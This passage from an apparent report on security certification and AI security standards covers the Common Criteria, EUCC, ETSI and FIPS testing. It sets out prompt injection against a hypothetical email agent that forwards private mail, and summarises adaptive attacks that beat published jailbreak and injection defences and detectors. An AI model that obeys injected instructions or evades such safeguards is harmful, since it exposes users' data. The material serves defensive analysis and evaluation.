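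In a second case, a certified library from Atmel offered two versions of certain cryptographic operations, one secure and one fast. Its security target accurately stated that the fast version lacked protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use. A certified card built on this library leaked its keys through timing. The researchers who discovered the leak think the card's designers probably chose the fast version by mistake.

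### Collaborative profiles

*Collaborative protection profiles*, which began to appear in 2015, were meant to address some of these complaints. A group of vendors, with input from governments and academics, agrees on one profile for a whole class of product. The profile replaces the choice of EAL and can specify tests as well as requirements. This approach fits the US branch's decision in 2014 to test only specific features.

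For example, to test encrypted connections under the older approach, evaluators might study the design and look for ways to break it. Under a collaborative profile, they might instead offer the device an expired certificate and confirm that it refuses to connect. Any competent laboratory should get the same result, the vendor can run the test in advance, and buyers can compare products. But the profile removes the chance for a curious evaluator to find something its writers hadn't considered.

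Anderson thinks vendors captured these profiles too. By 2020 the catalogue included many American firewalls and routers, and Japanese printers and fax machines. He explains that a secure fax machine is simply one that behaves as a fax machine should, and that it doesn't encrypt faxes. He warns that most customers can't distinguish a collaborative profile that counts as EAL4 from an EAL4+ evaluation under the old rules. But a modest test that everyone can repeat is still useful, provided the certificate doesn't suggest a deep search for flaws.

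### The European scheme

The European Union kept the emphasis on depth. Its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, is the first scheme created under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) replaces the seven EALs on the label with two levels, "substantial" and "high". The level depends on AVA_VAN, the part of the Common Criteria that grades the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5 according to how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. Grades 1 and 2 count as substantial, and 3 to 5 as high.

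Some of the rules deal with misuse of a certificate's scope. A certificate or its accompanying report must state whether it covers the whole product or only parts. Vendors can't assess themselves, and they must promise to advertise the product as certified only within that scope and to sell units "strictly identical" to the one evaluated. If a vendor narrows the scope of an existing certificate, the certification body must withdraw it and issue a new one. *Chain of trust* found vendors who had narrowed the scope in response to a vulnerability instead of fixing the product.

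Certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Thales' *Introducing EUCC* says that the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two about six weeks after the launch. One went to a Thales smartcard for tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours. *One Year of EUCC*, by atsec, a company that runs both a certification body and laboratories, reports that the older national schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* records that a second amendment, adopted in December 2025, changed the rules on series of related products and on keeping a certificate valid when a product changes.

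Recognition of EUCC certificates outside the EU is still provisional. Members of the worldwide arrangement accept certificates from public bodies that already belonged to it, but certificates from private bodies need extra government oversight. ENISA calls this a short-term solution.

The wider programme has moved slowly. A European Commission paper on revising the Cybersecurity Act lists the "stalled implementation" of the certification framework among the problems to solve. According to Viou (2026), in *EUCC*, the revision was proposed in January 2026 and aims to speed up the adoption of schemes.

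An AI product would face a further obstacle to certification at the two highest grades, AVA_VAN 4 and 5. The EUCC normally allows these grades only where an agreed evaluation method exists, and the two technical domains with such methods are smartcards and hardware in tamper-resistant boxes. Other products need a specially approved protection profile or an exception from the national authority. CCLab's *Is EUCC Enough*, a commercial article on the scheme, also calls the European process ill-suited to products that change continuously, including AI-based ones.

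### A protection profile for an email agent

The scheme's catalogue has fifteen product categories, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, and none is specifically for AI. The method does not exclude AI, though, because a vendor can write its own security target or place a product under "other devices and systems".

The following sketch of a hypothetical profile covers agents that read a user's email, summarise it, draft replies and send them. The target of evaluation includes a particular version of the language model, the developer's instructions to it, and the software that connects it to the mail server.

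| Threat | Objective | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger logs in as the user | Only the user can give the agent orders | The agent requires a password and a second proof of identity |
| An eavesdropper reads mail between the agent and the server | Mail stays confidential on the way | The agent encrypts every connection by a named method |
| An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent forwards private mail to that person | Incoming mail can't cause the agent to send private mail to strangers | The agent sends mail only to addresses the user has approved |
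| The agent does something harmful and nobody can find out what | The user can reconstruct its actions | The agent logs each message it reads or sends |

The profile also needs assumptions. Two reasonable ones would be that the user's computer is free of malicious software and that the mail provider's administrators are honest, since an agent can't do much about either.

Now suppose the profile includes one more assumption, "incoming messages are trustworthy". The third threat, prompt injection, then has no attacker, so it drops out along with its objective and its requirement. The profile still looks complete and consistent, because every remaining threat has an objective and every objective has a reason. The laboratory tests the login, the encryption and the log, and all three work. When it searches for vulnerabilities, it considers attacks in the environment the profile describes, where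 nobody sends a hostile email. A higher EAL wouldn't help, because the evaluators would examine the same three functions more closely.

The resulting certificate would be valid, and every statement in it could be true, but it would have almost no value because a real mailbox accepts messages from anyone who knows the address.

Both studies by Janovsky and colleagues discuss a certified network camera whose security target treated the network as trusted. The 2023 study quotes the certification report: "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, the obvious place to attack it.

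The email profile could get much the same effect with more respectable wording. It could assume that the user carefully reviews everything the agent does, although people buy such agents to avoid reading all their email. Or it could leave the language model out of the target of evaluation, perhaps because another company runs it, so that the certificate covers only the software that connects to the mail server. The EUCC's rules on scope would force the vendor to disclose this exclusion. The assumption about careful users would be harder to spot, because the certificate could still cover the whole product.

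If the threat stays in, someone has to write a requirement that a laboratory can test. "The agent must not follow instructions in incoming messages" is too broad, because a colleague's email that says "please send me the report by Friday" also contains an instruction, and the user may well want the agent to follow it. Evaluators would soon argue over which instructions count, as the Orange Book's evaluators did over "named objects".

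The requirement in the table avoids this difficulty because ordinary software can enforce it. A laboratory can send the agent hostile messages, make the model attempt to email an unapproved address, and confirm that the software blocks the attempt. But an attacker who is already on the approved list could still extract private mail, and a hidden instruction could make the agent give the user a false summary. A profile should list both as threats it doesn't cover, next to its assumptions, so that buyers can see them before relying on the certificate.

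## Security requirements written for AI systems

Standards bodies and governments have written several sets of security requirements specifically for AI, but few of them have legal force. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. Its Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, applies to *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Once the high-risk rules take effect, a company that sells such a system will have to make it resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the company will also need measures against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. An ordinary office email agent would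 probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't cover it.

Article 15 does not set a level of resilience or name a test. European law usually leaves such details to standards bodies. If the European Commission then cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard is called *harmonised*, and regulators presume that a company following it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that the method is good enough.

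### The draft European standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18282, the standard for Article 15's security requirements. Under the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the provider of a system first describes the circumstances in which people will use it. The provider then identifies vulnerabilities and threats specific to AI, decides which risks matter, chooses measures, tests them and documents the work. The draft takes its list of attacks from Article 15 and has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each one. The part on testing covers poisoned data, adversarial examples, leaks of confidential information, red teaming, how much testers should assume an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria.

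The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. A provider could therefore follow it closely and still run the model on a badly secured server, which a sensible attacker would target first. Providers who can't reasonably use a technique may choose another measure if they justify it in their technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC also state that the draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, which is honest, since many attacks on AI have no known fix. But they also promise "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate, and it's hard to see how objective these can be if providers may substitute their own measures. Much will depend on whether assessors are willing to reject weak justifications.

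prEN 18282 is a draft and has no legal force. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published it on 15 May 2026 and took comments until 15 July. To speed up AI Act standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have adopted an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held for the version after the published one. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a serious gap that a reviewer found this summer may remain in the published standard.

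### ETSI's baseline and the American documents

ETSI, which writes standards for telecommunications and computing, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of old models and data. The standard divides the work among developers, the organisations that operate their systems, and those who control the data.

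Some of its provisions suit AI well. Operators and developers must give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, which would limit the damage a hijacked email agent could do. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the operators, who must tell the users. Nobody has a fix for prompt injection, so requiring disclosure is probably more useful there than requiring a fix.

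"Must" in the standard applies only to those who choose to follow it or whose customers insist on it. EVS (2025), the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation behind its edition, so following the standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. National standards bodies had to endorse it by 30 September 2026 and withdraw any conflicting standards, but companies have no such obligation. The British government plans to align its voluntary code of practice on AI security with the standard, according to the news service wired-gov. In January 2026, wired-gov also reported that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, the companion document on assessing conformance.

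Engineers often use three other sets of documents alongside these:

- NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy from March 2025, contains no requirements, so nobody can comply with it, but people who write standards can borrow its terms. ETSI lists the older 2023 edition as background reading.
- NIST is also working on *control overlays*, which adapt its general list of security measures to particular kinds of AI system. The general list, SP 800-53, has 1,000 measures in 20 families, as Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, noted when they called for an AI equivalent. NIST published a concept paper for the overlays in August 2025. US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, while most private companies can choose.
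- OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes lists of the ten main risks in applications built on language models and in agents, along with a guide to testing AI systems. Prompt injection comes first in the 2025 list for language models. These documents have no legal force either, but they are closest to what a tester does at the keyboard.

### How assessors could check the requirements

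An assessor can check a requirement by reading documents, by running a repeatable test with a pass or fail result, or by having a skilled attacker try to defeat the system. The table applies this distinction to four of ETSI's mandatory provisions.

| What ETSI requires | How to check it | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers and operators publish a clear policy on reporting vulnerabilities | Read the policy | Whether anyone acts on the reports |
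| Developers release cryptographic hashes of the model components they share | Repeatable test | Whether the original model was safe |
| Developers who offer customers a programming interface to a model apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of requests | Repeatable test for the limit, attacker's judgement for the rest | Whether a patient attacker can succeed within the limit |
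| Developers and operators design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Attacker's judgement | Whether a better attacker would succeed |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if someone alters the file. A tester calculates the hash of the model file they received and compares it with the one the developer published, and any competent laboratory will get the same result. But a matching hash doesn't show whether the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

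Laboratories could easily disagree about whether a system can "withstand adversarial attacks", because ETSI's wording doesn't specify how capable the attacker is, how long the attack may take or how often it has to succeed. One laboratory might try a hundred published jailbreaks and find that none of them works, while another might have an expert spend a week designing an attack for the same system and succeed.

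The standard has 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and are mandatory for anyone claiming to follow it. By a rough count, an assessor could check about 40 of these 49 mainly by reading documents and interviewing staff, including those on training programmes, risk assessments, inventories, recovery plans and notices to users. Four suit a repeatable test: the hashes, the logging of actions, the limits on permissions, and the separation of development from other environments. Five depend largely on what an attacker could do, including the protection of sensitive data and of the model's parameters. Others might move a few provisions from one group to another, but only a very different reading would change the finding that most can be checked mainly through documents and interviews.

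ETSI requires developers to test everything they release, but it sets no result that the system has to reach, so an assessor can check compliance by looking at the test records. The standard recommends but does not require independent testers and new tests after a major update, although these are two of the provisions most likely to reveal a weakness.

Documentation can help developers respond to an attack. ETSI recommends that developers record the web address and date of every page they use for training. If someone later reports that an attacker poisoned a certain page in March, a developer can use these records to find out whether the model was trained on it, which may be impossible without them.

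### Certifying an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, relies even more on documents because its requirements apply to an organisation rather than a product. It describes a *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews by which an organisation controls its work with AI. An auditor reads the records, interviews staff and checks that they follow the organisation's procedures. The certificate names the organisation and the activities covered, rather than a model version as the target of evaluation. The auditor does not have to test any system by attacking it. No general law requires companies to hold this certificate, though customers can ask for one.

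Suppose a company with such a certificate sells an email agent, and a hidden instruction in a message makes the agent forward private mail. The company may have followed its procedures by assessing this risk, recording it, assigning someone to watch it and accepting it. If so, the certificate was accurate and the auditor did nothing wrong. The buyer was mistaken if they read the certificate as a claim about the agent's security, though the company's marketing may well have encouraged that reading.

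A product test has the opposite weakness. It can show that this version of the agent blocked mail to unapproved addresses, but it gives little information about next month's version. A well-run management system should catch a developer who tries to remove the block without review. A buyer of an agent that changes often would therefore like to see both kinds of certificate.

The AI Act makes a similar distinction between organisations and their products. Besides meeting Article 15, providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), or EN 18286, sets out requirements for one. The vote on it closed in June 2026, while prEN 18282, the standard for product security, was still open for comments. EN 18286 is therefore further along, although its catalogue entry gives its status as "Not Harmonized". This may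 be partly because drafters can adapt decades of experience with management systems but have far less experience with testing AI.

### The dispute over writing standards now

Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thinks the record should lower expectations. In a case study for Microsoft, he calls setting security standards and testing against them "at best a partial success", but also the closest thing to an answer that anyone has. According to Microsoft's overview of the case studies, he is also concerned that early choices carry the "DNA" of their historical moment, and the experts from all eight fields agreed that these choices are hard to undo.

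The Orange Book focused on military secrets, and the European work on AI may also give too much weight to one set of threats. The attacks listed in Article 15 of the EU AI Act mostly come from research on classifiers and other models that learn from data. The list doesn't name prompt injection, which has to fit under inputs that cause a mistake. The CEN and CENELEC draft defines prompt injection, but it has about eleven pages on measures against the five listed problems, each with its own set of clauses, and only about a page, in a single clause, on threats to generative AI. That balance looks wrong for someone securing an email agent in 2026.

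Ciaran Martin, who founded and led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, he recalls the common complaint that people built the internet without security in mind. With AI, he says, governments can outline future requirements early so that companies can start preparing. Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, add that failing to govern in time can also lock in flawed systems. This seems a good argument against waiting, but it only partly answers Baker, because a standard written early also has to be easy to revise. The European plan to start on the next version immediately after publication would help if the committee carries it out.

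Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, raises a different objection in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*. He argues that NIST's recent documents on software and AI aren't standards in the usual sense, because they don't make anyone's practice more uniform. NIST did once try to write such standards, after a 1965 law required it to set uniform federal standards for data processing. It published only 27 in the first decade, despite devoting nearly four-fifths of its budget to the task, and most covered simple matters such as punch cards and codes for counties. NIST estimated that a new standard took three years to develop internally, or five with an industry group. It published 97 more in the following decade, but has since withdrawn nearly all of them.

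NIST returned to the field after 2013 with voluntary frameworks. In a podcast, *Bryan Choi on NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Rozenshtein, Choi and Patja, 2024), Choi describes their basic pattern, in which an organisation plans for its risks, detects them when they occur, and then limits the harm. Two companies can follow the same framework and do entirely different things, which matters in court. An Ohio law of 2018 protects businesses from certain data-breach lawsuits if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Choi doubts that such a framework can supply a single standard of reasonable care, and takes NIST's retreat as strong evidence against uniform mandates from a central agency.

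He attributes the failure mainly to software itself. A toaster's maker can test it thoroughly because it does one thing, but software can do almost anything, and nobody has the time or computing power to test every path through a large program. AI makes this worse. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) lists the lack of universal definitions and the explosion of possible uses among the obstacles to standards for AI.

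There are two good replies to Choi. One is that the history he recounts is stronger evidence against broad standards than against narrow ones. The federal standards that NIST still maintains are mostly about cryptography, where a specification can state exactly what a correct program produces. The requirement to publish hashes is similarly narrow, so there is little reason to delay it until someone can define a secure model.

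The other reply is that a flexible framework can change behaviour without making it uniform. Stewart Gloster and Bruce give the example of *zero trust*, a design in which a network checks every request, even those from inside. They say that NIST's guidance shaped it and that government purchasing rules encouraged it. They also credit FISMA, the federal law on agencies' information security, with helping to turn security from an afterthought into a priority. Choi, speaking to Rozenshtein and colleagues, notes that cybersecurity kept getting worse in the decade after that law. Neither point shows much about the law's effect, because attacks were increasing anyway and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

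The internet's success with technical standards is weak evidence that security standards for AI would work. Supporters of standards can cite the internet and mobile networks, which *Private Standards-Based AI Governance* (Mueller, 2025) mentions among the fields where standards became dominant. A phone that departs from the standard fails to connect, so its maker finds out at once, while a company that gets a security requirement wrong may not find out for years.

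Liu (2026) reports in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight and restructured NIST's AI safety institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026 it then created a federal review framework for the most advanced models. Given these changes, a company that builds its security programme around NIST's current priorities can't be sure those priorities will last.

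Martin's other main proposal is to match requirements to the risk. He recalls that British guidance once told small firms living from week to week to adopt defences fit for a nation-state, which they could never have afforded. He adds that if a start-up has to meet "14 impossibly high technical standards" before its first sale, buyers lose the newcomers they want. He would expect much more from critical services. Around 2018, British telecoms companies asked the government for binding rules because a board approves expensive security more readily when its competitors have to pay for it too. He suggests five basics for everyone: working out what matters most, protecting it, detecting intruders, limiting the damage and recovering quickly.

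Deciding who belongs in which tier is difficult. Martin himself says that measures of what works in cybersecurity are very hard to find, so regulators tend to use something easy to count, such as company size. Company size would work badly for AI, since a firm of five people can rent a powerful model and build an agent that reads thousands of customers' mail. The AI Act instead sets its tiers mainly by use, which is better. Microsoft's overview supports this approach with the experience of genome editing and nanoscience, where risks became easier to assess once people knew the application. It would make sense for the tiers to also reflect an agent's permissions, because an email agent that only drafts replies carries much less risk than one that sends them, even in the same office.

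## Conformance tests and proofs

Requirements are easiest to test when a specification fixes the right answer in advance, as it does for many requirements in cryptography. Since the mid-1990s, the US and Canadian governments have tested *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys, under the US federal standard FIPS 140. In its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST tells US federal agencies to treat data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

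### Known answers for a cipher

A vendor first has a laboratory test each algorithm in the module. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes an automated process in which the implementation sends NIST's server a list of what it supports, such as the message lengths it accepts. The server generates matching inputs, the implementation returns its outputs, and the server checks them. NIST never receives the implementation. Vendors can practise on a free demonstration server, but only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate.

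NIST has published sample values for several tests of AES, the standard US cipher. A known-answer test uses inputs whose correct outputs NIST worked out beforehand, and another test uses messages long enough to span several blocks. In the Monte Carlo test, the implementation feeds its outputs back in as new inputs thousands of times, so one mistake makes the final output wrong.

These tests work well because AES has exactly one right output for each key and block of data. In a good cipher, changing one bit of the input also changes about half the bits of the output. A mistake in one step therefore usually makes the output wrong for nearly every input, so even a short test will reveal it. Vendors have little to gain from preparing for a particular test, since the server generates new inputs and the easiest way to pass is to implement AES correctly.

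An AES implementation can produce correct outputs in testing and still be insecure. A dishonest programmer could write a version that fails only on one secret input, and a test that never looks at the code would almost certainly miss that input among the 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. A card can also return the right answer but leak its key through the time it takes. NIST's *Validation Notes* rightly state only that an AES implementation conforms to the published standard, as checked with a named set of tests.

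The laboratory then examines the module as a whole, including how it stores keys, who may use which functions and, for hardware, how it responds to tampering. The standard has four levels, of which level 4 is the highest. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the laboratory's submission and issue the certificate. By April 2026 they had validated over 5,000 modules, of which over 1,000 were still active. They now certify new modules to the third version of the standard, FIPS 140-3. They planned to restrict modules certified under the second version to existing systems after 21 September 2026.

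### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was a roughly $4,000 card that banks put in a computer to protect the cryptographic keys for their cash machines. It was the first device of its kind to reach level 4. It had a tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors to stop a thief from opening it, but in 2001 researchers at Cambridge extracted the keys without opening it.

The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes an attack on the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software a bank used to send commands to the 4758 card. IBM supplied the CCA free with the card. According to the paper, evaluators had validated the hardware and firmware to level 4 and the operating system to level 3, but nobody had validated the CCA.

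The CCA was supposed to prevent any single employee from learning the bank's most sensitive keys. It used triple-DES, which applies an older cipher, DES, three times with a key of two 56-bit halves. The card encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right and encrypts with the left again. If the halves are equal, the second step undoes the first and the result is ordinary DES, which lets the card work with older equipment. In 2001 people could already find a 56-bit key by brute force, but a search through all 112-bit keys takes 2⁵⁶ times as long.

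Murdoch and colleagues explain how an insider could get around this. The insider has the card generate keys with equal halves and finds two of them by brute force. The CCA didn't bind the halves of a key together, so the insider can build a new key from one half of each. The halves of the new key differ, so the card accepts it as full strength and exports the bank's other keys encrypted under it. The insider knows the new key and can decrypt those keys.

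The attack required about 20 minutes alone with the card, one person's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. (In the abstract of *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond give the time with the card as a single ten-minute session.) A thief could steal keys including those a bank uses to calculate its customers' PINs. IBM fixed the software in February 2002. In *Re*, a reply from IBM on a security mailing list, Arnold (2002) wrote that no attacks using this method had been reported.

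The researchers added that they had not broken the FIPS validation, because it had never covered the CCA. Evaluating the CCA as well might not have helped on its own. The University of Cambridge team described the attack as relying purely on faults in the specification, so a laboratory that compared the CCA with its specification could have found that every command did what IBM intended, and passed the CCA.

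### ROCA

Evaluators had certified the part that contained ROCA, the weakness in Infineon's key-generation library described earlier. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) report in *ROCA* that the flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified under both FIPS 140-2 and the Common Criteria (at EAL5+).

The keys were for RSA, in which a device picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can factor N gets the private key. Infineon's library built its primes in the form

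p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where k and a vary from prime to prime and M is the product of the smallest primes (2, 3, 5 and so on, up to a limit that depends on the length of the key). This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been, enough for a known factoring method to work.

The same structure makes vulnerable keys easy to detect. Multiplying two powers of 65537 gives another power of 65537, so N is also a power of 65537 modulo M, which is almost never true of ordinary keys. Checking a key for this takes microseconds, and both its owner and an attacker looking for targets can do it.

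Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a vulnerable 1024-bit key on rented computers would cost $40 to $80, and a 2048-bit key $20,000 to $40,000. They had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys when they announced the flaw. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec et al., 2017) estimates that the flaw affected at least tens of millions of devices.

Each of these keys would have passed an ordinary check, because its factors were prime, it had the right length, and it encrypted and decrypted messages correctly. The fault was a resemblance between the keys, which nobody could see in a single key. A known-answer test doesn't help much either, because a key generator's output has to be unpredictable. A tester could supply fixed random numbers and compare the result with the specification, but that would only confirm that the library followed a flawed method.

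The discoverers had no access to Infineon's code. They found the flaw by generating a large number of keys on smartcards and studying their statistics. A laboratory could have done the same if someone there had thought to check whether the keys were predictable.

### Fixed sets of attacks on AI

A language model is more like Infineon's key generator than like a cipher, because many answers to a request are acceptable and the security requirement is that no input should produce certain bad ones. Testers have nevertheless built tests similar to known-answer tests. HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, such as requests for help with weapons or phishing emails, and testers count how often a model complies. AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks in simulated workplaces, plants hostile instructions in the material it reads, and checks whether the agent follows those instructions.

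With such sets, two laboratories can run the same prompts on the same model, and a developer can check whether an update has reintroduced a vulnerability that had been fixed.

We learn much less when a model passes a test built from published attacks than when a cipher passes a conformance test. A developer can train the model on those attacks until it refuses all of them, but it may have learned little except to recognise them, and attackers can write new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), written largely by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reports that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

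Keeping the prompts secret solves part of this problem. For AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, the industry consortium MLCommons gives developers one set of prompts for practice and scores models on another that it doesn't release. In October 2025 it added a preliminary jailbreak benchmark, which compares a model's safety score on ordinary hazardous requests with its score on the same kinds of request combined with known jailbreaks. The difference between the two scores allows a fair comparison of models under the same attacks, but it doesn't measure what someone could do by studying one model for a week.

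Scoring is also harder than in a cipher test. NIST's server only has to compare two strings of digits, whereas someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Testers usually give this job to another AI model, which can itself be fooled. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, success meant getting a model to print a chosen phrase, and the automated attacker learned to score highly by repeating the phrase many times. This exploited a known tendency of language models and gave no real evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked their successful attacks by hand.

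### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers on adversarial examples for image classifiers had met the same problem years earlier. They often tested a new defence against a weak or badly tuned attack and reported a success that didn't last. In 2020 Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one proved less robust than their developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points.

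AutoAttack standardises the method of attack but not the inputs. It computes a new altered image for each model and picture, so a developer can't pass by memorising a list. But a defence may happen to block this fixed procedure without stopping an *adaptive attack*, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

Nasr and colleagues applied this idea to 12 defences for language models, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores how close it came to working, keeps the promising ones and uses them to write the next. They carried it out in four ways:

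- *Gradient-based attacks* use the model's internal calculations to work out which words to change.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a second language model to write attacks. It sees the target's response and a score, revises its attempt over five rounds, and improves over many such sessions.
- *Search* keeps a pool of candidate attacks and has a language model produce variations on the best ones.
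- *Human attackers*, more than 500 of them, competed online for $20,000 in prizes. A later section deals with human red teaming.

The table gives the highest automated success rate reported for each defence, with the rate from earlier tests where the text states one.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
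| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% (as low as 1% with fixed attacks) |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to block harmful requests | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% (2% with fixed attacks) |
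| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text for attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested (almost no missed attacks in the original tests) |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Training against known attacks did no better than adding instructions to the prompt. Detection was particularly difficult because many successful attacks looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block much legitimate text.

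Part of the rise comes from persistence, because the adaptive attackers had many tries at each goal, while a fixed test usually makes one attempt with each prompt. Some attackers also had help that an outsider might not get, such as the detector's confidence score after each attempt. The team assumed plenty of computing power and didn't measure how much each defence took to break. They also picked the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table is a poor guide to which defence is best.

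The original claims still don't hold, though, because real attackers can also try many times and anyone can read a published defence. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven, since hundreds of people competed against one program, but a popular product will face hundreds of people too. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They don't think adding more detectors solves the problem, because their attacks also got through combinations of them.

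A laboratory could still write a repeatable procedure for adaptive testing by fixing the attacker's time, computing budget and knowledge of the defence, while leaving the choice of attacks open. The result would depend on the attackers' skill, unlike the result of an AES conformance test.

### Proof as the strongest kind of conformance

*Formal verification* covers every possible input to a program, while even a very good test tries only some. An engineer writes the specification in mathematical language and then proves that the program satisfies it, usually with software that checks each step. The Orange Book required a proof of this kind for the design of any system in its highest class, A1.

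Suppose a payment program should never send more than $100, so it sends the requested amount or $100, whichever is smaller. If the request is at most $100, the program sends that amount, and if the request is larger, it sends $100. These two cases cover every possible request, which proves that the program never exceeds the limit, even for amounts nobody will ever test. Real proofs are much longer but work the same way.

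The proof doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. A request for minus $500 also satisfies the specification, and depending on the bank's software, it might take money out of the recipient's account. The IBM 4758's designers made a subtler mistake of the same type. A proof that the CCA followed its specification would not have ruled out the attack, because the specification allowed it. A proof can also fail because of the underlying hardware, as Spectre showed for seL4.

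Nobody can write the specification for an image classifier, because no formula states which arrangements of pixels show a cat. Researchers instead prove the more limited claim that small changes to a particular picture can't change the classifier's answer.

### Randomised smoothing

The best-known method for large networks is *randomised smoothing*, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave an exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The guarantee is that this answer stays the same for every change to the picture smaller than

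R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, pA is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB is the probability that it gets the second most common. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

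This works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the leading answer's share can't fall below Φ(1.28 − d/σ) and the runner-up's can't rise above Φ(−1.28 + d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a probability. At d = 0.32, these bounds are 74% and 26%. At d = 0.64, both are 50%, and the guarantee ends. The argument doesn't depend on the classifier's inner workings, so it applies to networks far too large to analyse directly.

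The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, where each value runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (fully bright). A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by only less than half a brightness step, out of the usual 255. Putting a sticker on the object or rotating the picture will normally change the pixel values by far more than the radius.

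A certified answer can also be wrong. If the classifier calls a cat a dog in 90% of the noisy copies, the same formula certifies "dog". In practice, the program estimates the two probabilities from a sample, so each certificate has a small chance, set in advance by the tester, of being invalid. More noise can extend the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images.

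### How far proofs reach for language models

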